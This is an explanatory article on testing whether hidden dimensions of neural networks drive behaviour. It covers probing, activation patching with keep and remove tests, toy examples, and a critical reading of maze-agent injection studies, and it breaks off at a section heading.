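# Testing whether specific hidden dimensions drive a neural network's behaviour: randomisation and activation injection

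## What it means for hidden dimensions to drive behaviour

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Between steps it holds a list of numbers, its hidden state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, often find that some of these numbers vary with something the network does, such as a maze-running agent's choice of route or a language model's refusal to answer. This correlation alone doesn't establish whether the numbers drive the behaviour. To find out, researchers record the hidden state in one run, put some of its numbers into another run (activation injection, which papers more often call activation patching), replace the rest with random values (randomisation), and observe what the network does.

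### Hidden states, units and directions

A recurrent network processes its input one time step at a time and uses its hidden state as memory. At time step $t$ it computes $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t)$, where $h_t$ is the current state, $o_t$ is what the network observes, and $f$ is the function it learned in training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied game-playing agents of this kind, whose hidden states contained between 256 and 512 numbers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes its input through a series of layers. For every token (a word or a piece of one) it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the list has 4096 entries. In both kinds of network the values change from step to step, so any claim about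 a hidden state must specify the layer, token or time step it refers to.

Each entry in the list is the value of one unit, or neuron. Many units stand for more than one thing. A single unit may respond to city names, date formats and programming keywords (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). A network can hold more features than it has units if each feature gets its own direction. A direction is a weighted mix of units. If the weights are $v_1, \dots, v_d$, the state's value along that direction is $v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The term "hidden dimension" covers both single units and other directions.

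Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is just the input pair turned through that angle. Input (1, 1) gives the state (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88: true. Input (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60: false.

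Suppose someone guesses that $h_1$ stores the first input, and tests this by copying $h_1$ from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. If the guess were right, the answer should flip to "true". The edited state is (0.60, 0.94), the sum is 1.54, and the answer stays "false". However, rotating each state back by 20 degrees makes its coordinates exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Copying the first of these coordinates between the same two runs, then rotating the edited state forward again, gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes "true". Both edits replaced one number out of two, but only the second used coordinates that match the inputs.

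Changing coordinates, editing some of them and changing back works in any number of dimensions. A chosen set of dimensions spans a subspace, and the remaining ones span its complement. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then $P = UU^\top$ projects onto the subspace they span. The state $h$ is the sum of $Ph$, the part inside the subspace, and $(I-P)h$, the part in the complement. In the network above, $U$ is the single column (0.94, 0.34).

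### Why a read-out is not enough

The usual way to find interesting dimensions is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from recorded hidden states while the network stays fixed. Most probes are linear. These give each unit a weight, add up the weighted values and compare the sum with a threshold, so the learned weights define a direction in the space of hidden states.

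If a probe does well on new states, the information is present at that site, but later steps may not use it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a state can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. For example, a state might consist of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where $h_2$ is a by-product of an earlier step and all later steps read only $h_1$. A probe on $h_2$ might be right every time, even though changing $h_2$ would never alter the output.

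Activations can also predict a behaviour without driving it if both have a common cause. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a layer whose activations predict very well whether a language model will refuse a prompt. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusal by separate routes, and the probe would be just as accurate. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. However accurate it is, probing gives evidence only of association (whether A goes with B), while intervention gives evidence of effects (whether changing A changes B).

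In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues cited evidence that probes can recover linguistic properties that a network's training task never required. They proposed removing a property from the network's state to see what the network can no longer do.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover nesting depth, the number of brackets still open, with a correlation of about 0.67, but removing the directions it had found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. The networks did depend on attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random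 link lowered it by about 1 point.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model with about nine billion parameters. The experimenters compared the features behind a probe for whether a statement is true with the features behind the model's answers. To identify these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Deleting features that the probe and the model shared flipped the output in up to 27 per cent of cases. Deleting an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6 per cent, and deleting a random set flipped it in 1 per cent.

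Deleting the direction a probe found doesn't necessarily remove the information from the network. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with two numbers. Suppose a network stores a binary fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the edited states reads $y$ from the second copy without loss. Task accuracy collapses if later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs $y$, because $y$ is still in the state.

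Jiang found this in trained networks too. In a small transformer that tracks bracket depth, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by close to a third, yet a refitted probe still scored 100 per cent. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models whose representations had appeared to have no effect on the task, this reduced accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms. Deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3 per cent.

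This casts doubt on some earlier negative results. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, taught image models 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a stroke. When they removed one of these concepts from the state, the probe's accuracy on it dropped to roughly chance, but the models' predictions on the same concept stayed far above chance. They suggested that the predictions relied on a different part of the state. They also warned that their removal method might explain the result, since it deleted only the most salient linear direction, and deleting more directions damaged every concept. A second copy of the concept that survived the removal would produce the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues' null result for depth is open to a similar doubt, and their further interventions indicated that the depth directions help determine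 where attention goes.

### Injection, and the keep and remove tests

Deletion shows only what a network loses. Injection can also bring a behaviour about where it would not otherwise occur, and it needs two runs. In the donor run the network does the thing of interest, and the researcher records its hidden state $h_d$. In the recipient run the network does something else, and its own state at the same site is $h_r$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher copies part of the state from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and watches whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards Paris points to a part of the state that deals with the landmark, and not with English grammar or with locations in general. (Heimersheim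 and Nanda call the two runs source and destination. Other papers write source and base, or clean and corrupted.)

To inject only a chosen subspace, one forms a mixed state:

$$h_{\text{mix}} = h_r + P\,(h_d - h_r).$$

This is the recipient's state plus the projection of the donor-recipient difference onto the subspace. The mixed state matches the donor inside the subspace and the recipient outside it. Setting $P = 0$ leaves the recipient's state unchanged, while setting $P = I$ replaces all of it, which is whole-state injection. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state injection as the reference for every other intervention at a site because it transfers whatever the network computed there, without any learning or selection.

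Replacing $h_r$ with a vector $n$, which is either noise or a state from an unrelated run, gives two tests. The keep test injects $n + P(h_d - n)$, so the chosen dimensions hold the donor's values and all others hold values from $n$. The remove test injects $n + (I-P)(h_d - n)$, so the chosen dimensions hold values from $n$ and all others hold the donor's values. The names come from Li and colleagues, who labelled the conditions KEEP-TOP and REMOVE-TOP. They had found dimensions of their agents' memory that correlated strongly with the routes the agents took, but recognised that those dimensions might be a by-product and that the real control signals might be elsewhere.

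If the behaviour survives the keep test, the chosen dimensions are sufficient for it, because it does not depend on specific values in the remaining dimensions. If it fails in the remove test, the chosen dimensions are necessary, because the remaining dimensions cannot produce it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

A complete experiment has four conditions.

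| Condition | Chosen dimensions | All other dimensions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | recipient's values | recipient's values | how often the behaviour occurs anyway |
| Whole-state injection | donor's values | donor's values | whether the recorded state carries the behaviour at all |
| Keep | donor's values | random | sufficiency |
| Remove | random | donor's values | necessity |

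The other results mean little unless whole-state injection works. If injecting the full donor state doesn't change the network's behaviour, a failed keep test gives no evidence about which dimensions matter.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, ran a close variant of this test on Llama-3-8B, in which the dimensions they did not inject kept the recipient's own values instead of noise. They gave the model prompts with twelve worked examples of a relation, such as country to capital, and prompts in which they had destroyed the pattern, for instance by shuffling the answers. They then injected activations from the intact prompts into runs on the disrupted ones at layer 30, near the output, where they had picked out 73 of the 4096 dimensions. The model answered 40.0 per cent of questions correctly without injection, 65.5 per cent when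 they injected the whole state, and 60.5 per cent when they injected only the 73 dimensions. Injecting the other 4023 left accuracy at 40.0 per cent.

A change this specific could still be a side effect of disturbing the state, so Tang and colleagues added a random-subspace control. In a separate experiment, they injected states from a different relation and counted how often the model switched to that relation. Injection in the chosen subspace switched 58.8 per cent of answers, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and 2.5 per cent with no injection. This is good evidence that the chosen directions themselves matter. However, the result locates the information late in the computation and does not show where the model works out the relation.

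### Two bits and four rules

Tang and colleagues found that the chosen dimensions nearly sufficed and that the rest achieved nothing without them. Other combinations are possible, and they mean different things. A toy network with two hidden bits, $a$ and $b$, is enough to produce them all. (Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR gates to make much the same argument.)

Both bits equal 1 in the donor run and 0 in the recipient run. The rest of the network computes its output from the bits by one of four rules: $a$, $b$, "$a$ or $b$", or "$a$ and $b$". Under every rule the donor outputs 1 and the recipient outputs 0, so we can't use ordinary runs of these kinds to distinguish the rules. A probe wouldn't help either, because it would read both bits perfectly under all four. An injection succeeds if the recipient outputs 1. Randomising a bit means redrawing it as 0 or 1 with equal chance.

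Let $a$ be the chosen dimension and $b$ its complement. In the keep test, $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ is a coin flip. The rules "output $a$" and "$a$ or $b$" then always give 1, while "output $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" give 1 only when $b$ is 1, which is half the time. In the remove test, $a$ is the coin flip and $b$ stays at 1. Now "output $b$" and "$a$ or $b$" always give 1, while "output $a$" and "$a$ and $b$" give 1 half the time.

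| Rule | No injection | Whole state | Keep $a$, randomise $b$ | Randomise $a$, keep $b$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output $a$ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% | $a$ alone drives the output |
| output $b$ | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | $a$ is irrelevant |
| $a$ or $b$ | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $a$ and $b$ are redundant |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | $a$ and $b$ are needed jointly |

The four pairs of results are all different, so the two tests together identify the rule, but neither test does so alone. If the keep test gives 100 per cent, $a$ may be the sole driver or one of two interchangeable copies. If it gives 50 per cent, $a$ may be irrelevant, or it may be essential but useless without $b$. In the remove test, a result of 50 per cent fits both "output $a$" and "$a$ and $b$", and a result of 100 per cent fits both "output $b$" and "$a$ or $b$". The last two rules are easy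 to confuse in practice, because a researcher who randomises a dimension and sees no damage may dismiss it as irrelevant when the network also had a copy in another dimension.

The 50s in the table come from the coin flip and do not mean half an effect. If the experimenter filled the randomised bit with the recipient's 0 instead, every 50 would become 0 and the interpretations would stay the same. Keeping $a$ while randomising $b$ is both the keep test for $a$ and the remove test for $b$, so running both tests on a set of dimensions also tests its complement.

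Real results usually fall somewhere between the table's four labels. Suppose the network had three bits, all set to 1, and output whatever the majority of them said. If $a$ is kept and the other two are randomised, the output is 1 unless both random bits are 0, so the keep test succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If $a$ is randomised and the other two are kept, the output is always 1. So $a$ helps, but the network can do without it, and none of the four labels fits. In such cases the sizes of the effects matter, measured against the no-injection and whole-state results.

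A claim that a hidden dimension drives behaviour applies to particular conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results hold for the family of inputs tested and concern only what differs between the two runs. Joshi and colleagues limit their claims in a similar way. If editing a layer changes how often a model refuses, this is evidence that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against new attempts to get round it.

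Tests on a real network can also mislead in three ways that the toy network leaves out. First, a mixed state may be one that the network never produces on ordinary inputs (distribution shift). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant et al., 2025) constructs a case where such a state changes the output through dimensions that have no effect on ordinary inputs. Second, Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a search for dimensions that rewards large effects can find a subspace that moves the output further than the whole state does. Third, Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, so a remove test makes the usual ones look less important than they are.

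## Injecting a solved maze into a recurrent agent's memory

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, ran the keep and remove tests on an agent that finds its way through unfamiliar mazes. They recorded the agent's hidden state once it had solved a maze, injected that state into a run that had just begun, and counted the steps until the agent settled on a good route. A February 2026 paper, also with Jin Li as first author, describes the procedure more fully. Both papers report that a small set of dimensions carried the whole benefit of the injected memory. The results are consistent with that claim, but they could also have another explanation, because a recurrent network rewrites its hidden state at every step.

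### The agent and its mazes

Each maze is a 10-by-10 grid of cells. A generator turns each cell into an obstacle with 30 per cent probability and discards any maze with no way through. The agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if an obstacle is in the way.

The agent's memory is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network in which learned gates set how much of each hidden unit's value carries over to the next step. Li and Liu's network has 128 hidden units, and a final layer converts their values into probabilities for the four moves. The hidden state starts at zero in each new maze. When the agent reaches the goal, the simulator returns it to the start without resetting the hidden state, so the agent can use what it stored on the first attempt during the second.

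Li and Liu trained the network with an evolution strategy. In each round they made 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, ran them on 200 new mazes, and moved the weights towards the copies that did best. The score depended on the length of the agent's last route in a maze, so exploring at first did not lower a copy's score. After training, the agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes. It typically needed about 250 steps to explore a maze and settle on a route, and an injected memory might save most of that time.

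### Recording a solved state

Once the agent has settled, it follows the same route repeatedly. After each return to the start, it receives the same observations in the same order, and its hidden state follows a closed loop. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, repeating paths that a system returns to after a small disturbance. The state they inject, $h^*$, is a point on such a loop.

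To collect many loops, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one pass along a solved route and replayed them to the network repeatedly in place of the real maze. They started from 100,000 random hidden states, with a warm-up of 1,000 steps. Most of the states ended up on stable loops, but most of those loops gave the wrong moves. They call these "ghost orbits", because they last only while the recording keeps playing. An agent in the real maze would turn off the route, see different cells and leave the loop. They kept a loop only if it closed on itself to within about $10^{-5}$ and gave the right move at every step.

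### Matching hidden states to routes

To find the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the route, the experimenters had to represent routes of different lengths with the same number of values. They drew each route as an image of 21 by 21 pixels, or 441 numbers. Pixels on the route are brightest, and brightness falls linearly with distance from the route, so similar routes give similar images. In one check, the image of a route was 2.32 away from the image of a slight detour and 4.67 away from that of a larger one.

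Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) then looks for patterns that the hidden states and the images share. Let $x$ be a hidden state and $y$ the matching image. CCA chooses a vector of weights $u$ for the hidden units and a vector of weights $v$ for the pixels, so that the weighted sums $u^\top x$ and $v^\top y$ rise and fall together as closely as possible across all the samples:

$$\rho = \max_{u,v} \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{XY}\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{XX}\, u}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{YY}\, v}}$$

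The matrices $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ hold the covariances within the hidden states and within the images, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between the two. The fraction is the correlation between the two weighted sums. CCA then finds a second pair of weight vectors, whose sums are uncorrelated with the first pair's, and continues in the same way. Each pair is a canonical mode, and the modes are ordered from highest to lowest correlation. The number $u_i^\top x$ is the hidden state's coordinate on mode $i$.

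Li and colleagues fitted the modes to one average hidden state per loop. Averaging removes the differences between steps of a route, so the modes capture which route the agent is on but contain little information about how far along it is. The images also leave out other information, such as anything the agent remembers about cells away from the route. Any such information in the hidden state will mostly fall outside the top modes.

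Li and Liu reported that the first ten modes in the maze agent all had correlations above 0.8. Part of this correlation could be trivial, because two agents that follow the same route output the same moves, so their hidden states must have something in common even if neither holds a map. Li and colleagues tested this with 10,000 fake loops. For every step of a real route, they drew a random vector and adjusted it until the output layer of an untrained network chose the same move as the trained agent. The fake loops therefore produced the right moves but contained nothing learned.

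Their correlations collapsed after the third mode, whereas the trained agent's stayed above 0.7 for the first ten. So the fourth to tenth modes reflect something learned in training. The control is less informative about the first three, which correlate with the route in both cases, perhaps because they are enough to determine the next move. It also measures only correlation, so Li and colleagues had to intervene to learn whether the agent uses the modes.

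### The injection

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Project.** Multiply the solved state by a matrix $A$ that converts hidden units into canonical coordinates: $z = Ah^*$.
2. **Randomise.** Replace all but the first $K$ coordinates with noise for the keep test, or only the first $K$ for the remove test.
3. **Map back.** Multiply the altered coordinates $\tilde z$ by the pseudo-inverse of $A$ to get an ordinary hidden state, $\tilde h = A^\dagger \tilde z$. The pseudo-inverse reverses $A$ as far as possible when $A$ has no exact inverse.
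4. **Run.** Start the agent with $\tilde h$ as its memory instead of zeros, and record how many steps it takes to converge on a route.

The intervention happens once, before the first move. From then on the network updates its hidden state as usual.

Li and colleagues plotted the convergence times as histograms, one for each condition, and reported where each histogram peaked.

| Condition | Memory at the start | Peak of the convergence times |
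|---|---|---|
| No injection | zeros | about 250 steps |
| Whole-state injection | $h^*$ | about 50 steps |
| Keep | top $K$ modes of $h^*$, noise in the others | about 50 steps |
| Remove | noise in the top $K$ modes, the others from $h^*$ | about 250 steps |

Whole-state injection saved the agent about 200 steps. The keep test saved just as many, and the remove test saved none. The two-bit network gives the same pattern when the chosen bit alone drives the output. Li and colleagues concluded that the information needed for navigation lies almost entirely in the top modes and that the other dimensions are causally irrelevant to the task.

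They use "necessity" for the keep test when explaining the logic of the experiment. In the histogram caption, they correctly say that the keep test shows sufficiency and the remove test shows necessity. The slip doesn't change any of the results.

### Weighing the results

The keep test supports the conclusion most strongly because it disturbs the hidden state, apparently on a larger scale than the remove test, and does no harm. This counts against the possibility that the remove test wipes out the agent's memory of the maze only because any large disturbance would, whichever dimensions it hits. Li and Liu say that they typically chose the top five to ten modes. In a network with 128 units and as many modes, the keep test would then randomise at least 118 coordinates and the remove test at most ten.

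The remove test also helps address the worry that almost any injected state might speed the agent up. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) recovered correct answers from a language model by patching in hidden states, but random vectors of the same length also recovered the right answer 20.7 per cent of the time. In the maze experiment, however, the remove test injected a state that was far from zero and partly genuine, and the agent gained nothing. So the agent does not save 200 steps simply because its memory has some activity at the start.

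The argument from the keep test depends on how much each test changed the hidden state, which the number of randomised coordinates doesn't reliably indicate. CCA ignores how much a direction varies, since multiplying $u$ by a constant leaves the correlation unchanged. A direction in which the hidden state hardly moves can therefore rank first. Suppose that one unit has a standard deviation of 3 and another of 0.1, and that each has its own canonical coordinate, scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise of size 1 to the first coordinate moves the hidden state by 3, while adding the same noise to the second moves it by 0.1.

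If the top ten modes are all of the first kind and the other 118 are all of the second, the remove test shifts the hidden state by about $3\sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$ and the keep test by about $0.1\sqrt{118} \approx 1.1$, because the variances of independent noise add. The keep test's shift would then be nearly nine times smaller, and we could learn little about generic damage from its success. If the top modes have the smaller variances instead, the argument is stronger than it looked. The average distance between $\tilde h$ and $h^*$ in each test would show which is the case, but neither paper reports it.

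Li and colleagues also do not give the value of $K$, the distribution of the noise, or the number of mazes and runs behind the histograms. They report peaks without averages or spreads, so a minority of failures in the keep test, or of successes in the remove test, would not show in the figures they quote. They also report no random-subspace control. Li and Liu say that injecting random or weakly correlated dimensions brought negligible gains, but they give no numbers. The choice of modes was also flexible in the earlier work, where they mention picking dimensions by variance or sensitivity as alternatives to the highest correlations.

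Before CCA, Li and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the hidden states along the directions in which they vary most and allows the weakest directions to be dropped. They do not say how many dimensions they kept. The pseudo-inverse cannot restore what PCA drops, so the solved state has three parts: the top modes, the other modes and a discarded remainder. This is a problem because whole-state injection uses $h^*$ directly and so includes all three parts, while the keep and remove tests both lose the remainder.

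This hardly matters for the keep test, since the agent did well without it. The remove test is more vulnerable because it is supposed to preserve everything outside the top modes. If the remainder held a second copy of the route, the remove test would destroy both copies, and the top modes would look necessary when they were not. A direction that varies little can still have a large effect if later weights amplify it. Li and Liu's text says they did not reduce the data before CCA, but their workflow diagram includes PCA. The diagram still shows 128 neural features after that step, so PCA may have only rotated the axes without losing anything.

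In the introduction to the 2025 paper, Li and Liu also make the stronger claim that disturbing the top modes doubles the length of the agent's path and halves its success rate, but they present no data for either figure. Their histograms show convergence times, which in the remove test return only to the level of an ordinary run. The agent has therefore lost the benefit of the injection but none of its own ability. Halving its success rate would probably require disturbing the top modes while the agent is running. Li and Liu list continuous and intermittent interventions among their methods but give no results for them.

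The 2026 histograms may not be new evidence either. Their peaks match those in the 2025 paper, at 250, 50, 50 and 250 steps. Li and colleagues do not cite the earlier paper or say whether they repeated the experiment. They mention hidden states of 256 to 512 units, against 128 in 2025, which would suggest a new run if that range applies to this agent. Without a clearer statement, it is safer to count the two reports as one experiment. Li and colleagues also ran the injection on only one kind of agent, the GRU trained by evolution in the maze, though they found high correlations between hidden states and routes in several games, with other network designs and training methods.

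### How a recurrent network refills randomised dimensions

Better reporting and a few more controls could close all of these gaps. The remaining difficulty comes from the test's design, which randomises the hidden state once and then leaves the network many steps to repair it.

Consider a memory of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, with the update rule

$$a_{t+1} = a_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = a_t.$$

At each step, the agent chooses its move from $b$ alone, and then $b$ takes the value of $a$. The right value for both numbers is 1. The keep test for $a$ leaves $a$ at 1 and replaces $b$ with a coin flip, so the first move may be wrong but every later move is right. The remove test replaces $a$ with a coin flip and leaves $b$ at 1, so the first move is right but every later move follows the random value of $a$. Measured over 50 steps, the keep test succeeds almost perfectly and the remove test fails half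 the time. Every move depends directly on $b$ and none on $a$, yet these results match the pattern that should mean "$a$ alone drives the output". The keep test doesn't reveal the agent's need for $b$ because $a$ refills $b$ after the first move.

A GRU can do the same. Its update for unit $i$ has the form

$$h_i' = (1-g_i)\,h_i + g_i\,c_i,$$

where the gate $g_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and $c_i$ is a candidate value that the network computes from the current observation and the other hidden units. If the gate is at 0.1, a tenth of the old value disappears at each step, and the candidate value takes its place. After seven steps, less than half of any noise in $h_i$ is left. Some noise may come back through the candidate values, since these also depend on other randomised units. But if the kept modes and the observations largely determine the candidates, the randomised units will return to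 the values that belong to the solved route.

The amount of refilling that could have happened in 50 steps depends on how fast disturbances fade. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories approach or separate. A disturbance changes by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$ over $t$ steps, so it shrinks if $\lambda$ is negative. Li and Liu's histogram for the trained network peaks at about −0.004 per step, but in the text they give −0.1 to −0.4 as examples for mature, stable cycles.

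| Exponent per step | Left after 10 steps | Left after 50 steps | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 96% | 82% | 173 steps |
| −0.1 | 37% | 0.7% | 7 steps |

The interpretation of the keep test depends on which figure is right. At −0.004, most of the disturbance would still have been there when the agent converged, so its success would be good evidence that it can navigate with the wrong values in the other modes. At −0.1, the disturbance would have faded long before then, so the agent would have spent most of the run with an almost normal hidden state. Li and colleagues confirm that the exponents of trained agents are mostly negative and those of random networks positive, but they don't state a rate for the maze agent.

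Neither figure transfers directly to the keep test. Li and Liu measured the peak of −0.004 with disturbances of size 0.01, and the noise in the keep test was presumably much larger. Exponents also describe the distance between whole states, which can stay large even when particular coordinates recover. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports this in a transformer, where the steps are layers. After the experimenters erased one coordinate partway through the network, later layers rebuilt it to between 99 and 100 per cent of its former size from parts of the state that the erasure had not touched, but the state as a whole never returned to its original path. A slow average decay therefore does not rule out refilling.

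There is also reason to expect uneven decay in the maze agent. If every disturbance faded at 10 per cent a step, so would the difference between a memory of the solved maze and a blank one, and the injection could not help for long. Something must therefore preserve that difference. Some directions of the hidden state may fade very slowly, or the agent's own behaviour may sustain the memory. In the second case, the first few correct moves produce the observations of the solved route, which push the hidden state back onto its loop. Either way, the directions that distinguish one route from another would last, and CCA picks out those directions. Noise in the top modes would then persist, while noise elsewhere would fade. The keep test would succeed and the remove test would fail even if the agent relied on the other modes for every move.

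Li and colleagues found some direct evidence of recovery when they added random noise to the whole hidden state of agents that had already settled. In the mazes, the state soon returned to its loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two video games with many moving objects. Because the observations continued as before, this experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the undisturbed part of the memory and how much from the input. The ghost orbits suggest that the input can contribute a lot to recovery, since a repeated recording was enough to pull random hidden states onto stable loops.

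Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked an injected change from step to step in a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The scene was two discs moving and colliding in a box, and the model's hidden state had 192 dimensions. They edited the state once, within a four-dimensional subspace, to give one disc a different velocity, then let the model run without further input. After one step, only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of the change, measured by squared length, was still in that subspace, and the rest had moved into the other 188 dimensions.

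The change still had an effect. Chen and Liu used the network's Jacobians, the matrices that describe how a small change in one state alters the next, to calculate where the four directions should have gone. The new directions contained 87 to 97 per cent of the change after the first step and about as much after the twelfth. When they restarted the model from a state containing only the calculated change, the predictions kept most of their improvement, with medians between 74 and 103 per cent across nine trained models. An LSTM, a second kind of recurrent network, gave similar results.

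Chen and Liu left the other 188 dimensions at their normal values instead of filling them with noise, so their result doesn't quite show the refilling that the keep test would need. But it does show how quickly information can leave the dimensions where an experimenter put it. If the maze agent behaves similarly, the top $K$ modes are a good place to insert a route at step zero, but the route may be somewhere else by step two. A single intervention at the start can't show that these modes are "the key drivers" of navigation, as Li and colleagues call them.

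### Runs that would decide between the readings

Four further runs would separate the explanations, all with the same agent and the same measure.

| Run | If convergence peaks near 50 steps | If it peaks near 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a whole solved state from another maze | the benefit comes from something that solved states share | the state carries the route for a particular maze |
| Randomise $K$ random modes by an equal amount and keep the rest | the damage in the remove test was specific to the top modes | any disturbance of that size erases the memory |
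| Repeat the remove test with the part that PCA discarded put back | the discarded part held a second copy of the route | the top modes are necessary after all |
| Keep the top $K$ modes and redraw the noise in the others at every step | the agent can navigate without the other modes | the agent uses the other modes, or constant noise harms it in general |

The first run is worth doing because the recipient in this experiment is a blank memory, which differs from a solved one in more than the route. The solved state may also contain a general signal to stop exploring, or rough information about where goals tend to be. Most of the reported effect is probably specific to the route, since an agent can hardly go straight to a goal whose position it doesn't know. A mixture of route-specific and general effects would produce a peak somewhere between 50 and 250. A maze with two equally short routes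 would make the test sharper, because the experimenter could inject the memory of either route and see which one the agent takes. Convergence time alone doesn't show whether the agent followed the donor's route.

Liu and Chen (2026) show in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* that controls of this kind are practical. In the earlier study that introduced the four-dimensional change of velocity, they first confirmed that whole-state injection worked. They then compared the change with random changes of equal size and with changes meant for the wrong disc or the wrong moment. The velocity changes passed these controls, but an attempt to change a disc's position by the same method failed them, so an apparent success on position would have been misleading.

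The fourth run redraws the noise in the other modes at every step, so the kept modes can no longer refill them. The original keep test overwrites those modes only at the first step and then lets them change freely. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) describes interventions that range from adding a push to a dimension, which still depends on its own past, to a hard clamp, which fixes the dimension's value regardless of its past.

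Success in this run would be strong evidence for Li and colleagues' interpretation, but failure would be harder to explain, because constant noise could push the network into states it never reaches on its own. The experimenter could check for this by applying the same noise to an agent exploring a new maze with no injected memory. If that agent still converges in about 250 steps, the noise has not damaged its general ability, and the failure must come from losing something in the other modes that the solved route requires.

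A simpler measurement requires no new intervention. In the original keep test, the experimenter could record the randomised modes for the first 20 steps and compare them with the same modes in a run with the whole solved state. If they stay different while the agent makes the right moves, the agent doesn't need their solved-state values. If the differences disappear within a few steps, the modes have been refilled, and the moves to examine are those the agent made before the repair was complete. Convergence time is too coarse to reveal errors in those moves. The shortest route between opposite corners of a 10-by-10 grid takes 18 moves, so an agent could make wrong moves for the first five or ten steps and the histogram would still peak near 50.

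## Swapping the cheese-tracking channels of a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested what a chosen set of hidden dimensions carries, whereas Li and Liu, two years later, tested which dimensions of an agent's memory carry a route. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues suspected that eleven channels of their network held only the position of the cheese, so they replaced the values in those channels with values from other mazes. If they were right, swapping in values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the network's behaviour, however different the walls.

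The network has no memory and computes each move only from a picture of the whole maze. An experimenter can therefore repeat the swap at every step, and the refilling that complicates Li and Liu's keep test can't build up over time.

### Eleven channels out of 128

The network, which came from earlier work by Langosco and colleagues, has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter's responses form a grid called a channel. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 hidden dimensions.

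During training the cheese always lay in the top-right corner region of the maze. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. To find the part of the network behind the cheese-seeking, Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and picked out by eye eleven channels in which a patch of positive values followed it. Setting a single number in one of them, channel 55, to +5.5 was often enough to send the agent towards the matching part of the maze. They knew of no earlier work that had located a goal representation inside a trained agent.

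### The three swaps

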